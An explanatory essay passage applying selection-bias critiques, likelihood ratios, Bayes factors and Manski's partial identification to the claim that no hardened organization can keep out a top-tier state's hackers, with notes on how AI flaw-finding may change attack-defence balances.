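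Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, for labour repression. The scores explained about 7% of the differences in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since the scores were rough and the test was simple. But the five successes alone could not have tested it, because they included no slow-growing countries for comparison.

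A second example in the same paper is closer to the problem of state breaches. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions the theory requires. Seven times, such a country was invaded, or lost both a war and territory, and had no revolution in the next 20 years. Only one such defeat, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution in that time. A study of revolutions alone would have missed the other seven cases, just as a study of breaches alone misses the operations that failed.

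Applying this to the claim about states means comparing two hypotheses. Under "none can," a top-tier state has breached every hardened organization it seriously tried to breach. Under "one in ten can," one in ten of those organizations kept it out. If a list includes only organizations that were breached, all 14 organizations on it will have been breached under either hypothesis.

The usual way to compare two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Here both probabilities are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the list should not change anyone's estimate. The list would look the same even if nine in ten organizations could keep a state out.

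The result changes if someone picks the 14 organizations before finding out which ones have been breached. If every breach becomes public and all 14 turn out to have been breached, that outcome is certain under "none can" and has a probability of 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, under "one in ten can", so the ratio is 4.4. The result differs only because of how the 14 were chosen, since the facts about them are the same in both cases.

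The number of known breaches could also be informative if we knew how many organizations the state had tried to breach. If it had tried 100, and each successful breach had a 0.5 chance (*d*) of becoming public, we would expect about 50 known cases if no organization could keep the state out and about 45 if one in ten could. Chance alone would often change either number by five, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many organizations were targeted.

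Critics of selection bias can also choose the wrong comparison. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that disputes about it often get stuck on the appropriate frame of comparison. The relevant group here is hardened organizations that a top-tier state has seriously tried to breach. Adding thousands of small firms that no intelligence service cares about would make defence look easy, which is as misleading as looking only at breaches.

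Geddes thought studies of selected cases were still good for working out how something happens. RAND used known successes for this purpose when it listed ways attackers could get model weights. Selecting cases is fine for this but undermines claims about how often states succeed.

### Twenty organizations chosen in advance

Suppose a researcher names 20 hardened organizations before looking anything up, and a top-tier state has seriously tried to breach all of them. The researcher finds publicly known breaches at 14 and none at the other six. For simplicity, suppose the state breached each organization at most once, so *d* is the chance that a breach is publicly known.

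If "none can" is true, each organization has a known breach with probability *d* and a clean record with probability 1 − *d*. If "one in ten can" is true, the probabilities are 0.9*d* and 1 − 0.9*d*, because the state must first get in. The likelihood ratio multiplies the 14 known breaches and the six clean records:

ratio = (*d* ÷ 0.9*d*)¹⁴ × ((1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − 0.9*d*))⁶

The first part is (1 ÷ 0.9)¹⁴, or 4.37, because *d* cancels. With *d* at 0.5, the second part is (0.5 ÷ 0.55)⁶, or 0.56, so the ratio is 4.37 × 0.56, or about 2.5. The table gives the ratio for two other values of *d*.

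| *d* | Chance of exactly 14 known breaches if "none can" | Same chance if "one in ten can" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 15.4% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9.5% | 0.09 |

The same 14 breaches favour "none can" when *d* is 0.5 and count heavily against it when *d* is 0.9. If "none can" is true, the six organizations with clean records all have hidden breaches. With *d* at 0.5, half of all breaches stay hidden, so six is unremarkable. With *d* at 0.9, we would expect about two hidden breaches among the 20 organizations, so six would be very surprising. The evidence shifts from favouring "none can" to counting against it when *d* is about 0.74.

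A reader can turn a ratio into a belief by multiplying it by the odds they started with. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the standard review of the method, gives this as posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds. In a simple comparison like this, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. Depending on *d*, a reader who began at 50% for "none can" against "one in ten can" would move to 71%, 55% or 9%, and one who began at 90% would move to 96%, 92% or 46%.

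On Kass and Raftery's rough scale, a ratio of 1 to 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything higher is very strong. The ratios of 2.5 and 1.2 therefore fall in the lowest category. The ratio of 0.09 is positive evidence for "one in ten can", at about 11 to 1. Even known breaches at all 20 organizations, the best possible result for "none can", would give a ratio of only 8.2 (1 ÷ 0.9²⁰), because the two hypotheses make such similar predictions.

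The record is stronger evidence against more optimistic claims. If half of hardened organizations could keep a state out, 14 known breaches among 20 would be hard to explain. The likelihood ratio in favour of "none can" is about 1,400 with *d* at 0.5 and about 160 with *d* at 0.7, and it falls below 1 only when *d* is near 0.9. So a fair sample like this one could give a reader good reason to doubt that successful defence is common, but it would barely change their view of whether it is rare or impossible.

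### When nobody knows *d*

A reader who does not know *d* can average over its possible values, as Kass and Raftery recommend for any unknown quantity. For each hypothesis, the reader works out how probable the evidence is at every value of *d*, averages those probabilities weighted by how plausible each value is, and then takes the ratio of the two averages. If 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are equally plausible, the evidence has an average probability of 7.9% under "none can" and 8.8% under "one in ten can", a ratio of 0.9. The ratio is also 0.9 if every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. In both cases the 14 breaches hardly change the reader's odds between the two hypotheses.

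Averaging makes the uncertainty about *d* explicit but does not remove it. Someone who thinks *d* is probably low, because states hide well, will find that the evidence mildly favours "none can". Someone who thinks these organizations are under intense public scrutiny will find the reverse. Kass and Raftery advise checking how sensitive a conclusion is to such starting assumptions, and this one is very sensitive.

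In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Elliott Sober, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2008) suggests that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is defensible if it means that absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence of absence. To weigh an absence, we need the probability of finding nothing if the thing were there, and often no objective value for that probability exists. For the six clean records, that probability is 1 − *d*. Two careful people can agree on all 20 public histories and disagree about what they prove without either making an arithmetic mistake.

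A leaked list of intrusions at these organizations would help, because capture-recapture could then give an estimate of *d*.

### Bounds without assumptions

We can also ask what the 20 organizations show if we assume nothing about the six with clean records. The economist Charles Manski developed this method, called partial identification, for data with missing outcomes. Because the data contain no information about the missing outcomes, the method gives an interval (Manski, *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, 2003). The lower end counts none of the missing cases as having the outcome, and the upper end counts all of them.

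The state has certainly breached 14 of the 20 organizations, so the breached share is between 70% and 100%, depending on how many of the other six it also breached. That range includes both 100%, the share expected if no organization can keep a state out, and 90%, the share expected if one in ten can, so the data exclude neither possibility.

Assumptions narrow the interval. The calculations in this table ignore luck and divide the known share by *d*.

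| What we assume | Breached share |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the six | 70% to 100% |
| *d* is between 0.7 and 0.9 | 78% to 100% |
| *d* is exactly 0.8 | 88% |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Readers have little reason to believe the bottom row, which looks the most informative, because nobody has measured *d*.

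The interval is this narrow only because the researcher knew something about 14 of the 20 organizations. Much less was known about infections early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Manski and Molinari (2020) noted in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* that Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020. Without assumptions about people who weren't tested, the infected share could have been almost anything. The public record of intrusions is more like the Illinois data than the data on the 20 organizations. If the world has 1,000 hardened organizations and 14 have known breaches, the breached share is between 1.4% and 100%.

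Manski and Molinari narrowed their interval by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Most people would accept this, since doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. Illinois's infection rate then lay between 0.1% and 51.7%. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong.

We could do the same with the six organizations. Suppose investigators examine three of them thoroughly and find a breach at one and none at the other two. The breached total is then at least 15. If between 10% and 40% of clean findings are wrong, and the three unexamined organizations are no more likely to have been breached than the three examined ones, the breached share is between 76% and 88%. That would rule out "none can", but only under these assumptions. The assumption about unexamined organizations is weaker here than it was for COVID-19,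 because an organization that refuses to let investigators in may be the one with the worst monitoring. If we drop that assumption, the upper end rises to 94%. If we also allow that a top-tier state could fool the investigators every time, the upper end returns to 100%.

### Strong defenders attract more attempts

The calculations so far treat all hardened organizations as facing the same attackers the same number of times. But an organization often spends heavily on defence because it has something states want. Suppose a weapons laboratory stops 98% of operations and faces 100 of them, while a regional hospital stops 80% and faces three. The laboratory has an 87% chance of at least one breach and the hospital 49%. If the laboratory had also faced only three operations, its chance would have been 6%. Someone comparing only their breach histories might wrongly conclude that security spending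 does not work.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory Israeli government survey to analyse the 993 companies that knew about an official set of security guidelines. In the initial analysis, companies with more security measures reported more incidents. Attackers preferred some kinds of company, such as large ones, and many companies probably bought their protection after an attack.

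Gandal and colleagues corrected for both how attractive a company was as a target and timing. For the first, they included size, industry and use of online services. For the second, they looked at whether each company had fully carried out the guidelines that the government issued in 2017, at least a year and a half before the incidents in the survey. With these corrections, the relationship reversed. For large companies with e-commerce and cloud services, which had the highest risk, adopting all six basic measures, including two-factor login, prompt updates and encryption, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

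The survey provides little evidence about top-tier states, because it counted any attack that a company had to handle, including failed attempts, and most of the attackers were presumably criminals. Companies that follow official guidelines may also be more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, which may explain some of the improvement. But the reversal is a reason for caution about the record of state breaches, which nobody has corrected in this way. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, found that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm give spurious results, and that "focusing on harms alone breeds fatalism".

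The correction favours defenders only up to a point, because states also send better operations against better targets. Suppose the laboratory faced 100 attempts, three of them top-priority operations with bribed staff and tampered hardware. Its 98% success rate could then mean that it did almost perfectly against the other 97 and poorly against those three. In that case, a top-tier state would be much more dangerous to it than the average implies.

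### Whether past rates carry forward

The known cases span about 50 years, and an estimate built from them applies today only if the balance between attack and defence has stayed roughly the same. AI models that find software flaws in bulk, as Mythos did in Firefox, make that doubtful.

Faster discovery helps both attackers and defenders. In the earlier example, a defender with a 95% chance of stopping each of 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one breach. If AI doubles the attacker's success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 99.5%. If AI helps the defender more and the success rate falls to 2%, the chance drops to 64%. But AI also reduces the work each attempt takes, so the attacker can make more of them. With 200 attempts at a 2% success rate, the chance of a breach is 98%, so the defender is worse off than at the start despite stopping a larger share of attempts.

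Fixing many flaws can also leave a state with a way in. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and a state has secretly found ten. If the maker finds and fixes 400 flaws at random, the state will lose about four and keep six, and it needs only one. The maker would have to fix 95% of the flaws to bring the state's chance of keeping at least one down to 40%. In practice, the maker's finds would probably overlap with the state's more than random finds would, because people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws, and this helps a maker who finds them first.

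Past rates should predict future ones better for some methods of attack than for others. AI models that find flaws in browsers are quickly making past evidence about zero-days less useful. They do not make administrators harder to bribe, so past evidence about recruiting insiders may be nearly as useful as it ever was.

A reader who thinks old cases are only half as informative as new ones can count each as half a case, which means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. The ratio of 2.5 becomes 1.6, and the ratio of 0.09 becomes 0.3. Both move towards 1, so doubts about the past weaken old breaches as evidence for attackers and old clean records as evidence for defenders.

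Extrapolating from the most recent months would be just as hasty. Geddes describes a study by the economist Albert Hirschman of inflation in Chile up to 1961. Inflation had reached 84% in 1955 and was down to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that countries eventually learn to control it. Data up to 1972 showed no such learning, and the two low years turned out to be exceptions. Similarly, a surge of fixed bugs in 2026 might mark a lasting change, or defenders might be clearing a one-time backlog.

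### What hidden successes would change

People who believe that no organization can keep out a top-tier state have a serious reply, which is that the public never hears about the best operations, as RAND's interviewees and the leaked American budget suggest. On this view, the record understates what attackers can do, and correcting it can only make defenders' prospects look worse.

The reply is right about the number of intrusions. Hidden successes raise the total, so 70% is only a minimum for the breached share in the example.

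Hidden successes raise the likelihood ratio much less. As *d* falls, the clean records matter less and the ratio rises towards 4.4, the contribution of the 14 known breaches, but it can't go higher. Those 14 breaches also limit how low *d* can plausibly be. If *d* were 0.3, the chance of exactly 14 known breaches among the 20 would be about one in 460, even if the state had got into all 20.

The state may have got into each organization many times. If it had intruded 13 times at each one, and each intrusion had a 9% chance of becoming public, about 71% of the organizations would have a known case, which fits the 14 well. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on two unknown numbers instead of one, since we would need to know both how often the state intruded and how likely each intrusion was to become public.

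Accounting for hidden successes still leaves the number of attempts unknown. Early COVID-19 reports similarly lacked a full count of infections. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April 2020, but Manski and Molinari calculated that the true fatality rate was at most 8.6% once unrecorded infections were included. Their calculation assumed that the count of deaths was accurate, whereas for state intrusions the counts of both successes and attempts are incomplete.

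A state with 200 successes, known and secret together, may have made 4,000 attempts, a success rate of only 5%. If it made 50 attempts on each of 80 organizations, it could still have breached 74 of them.
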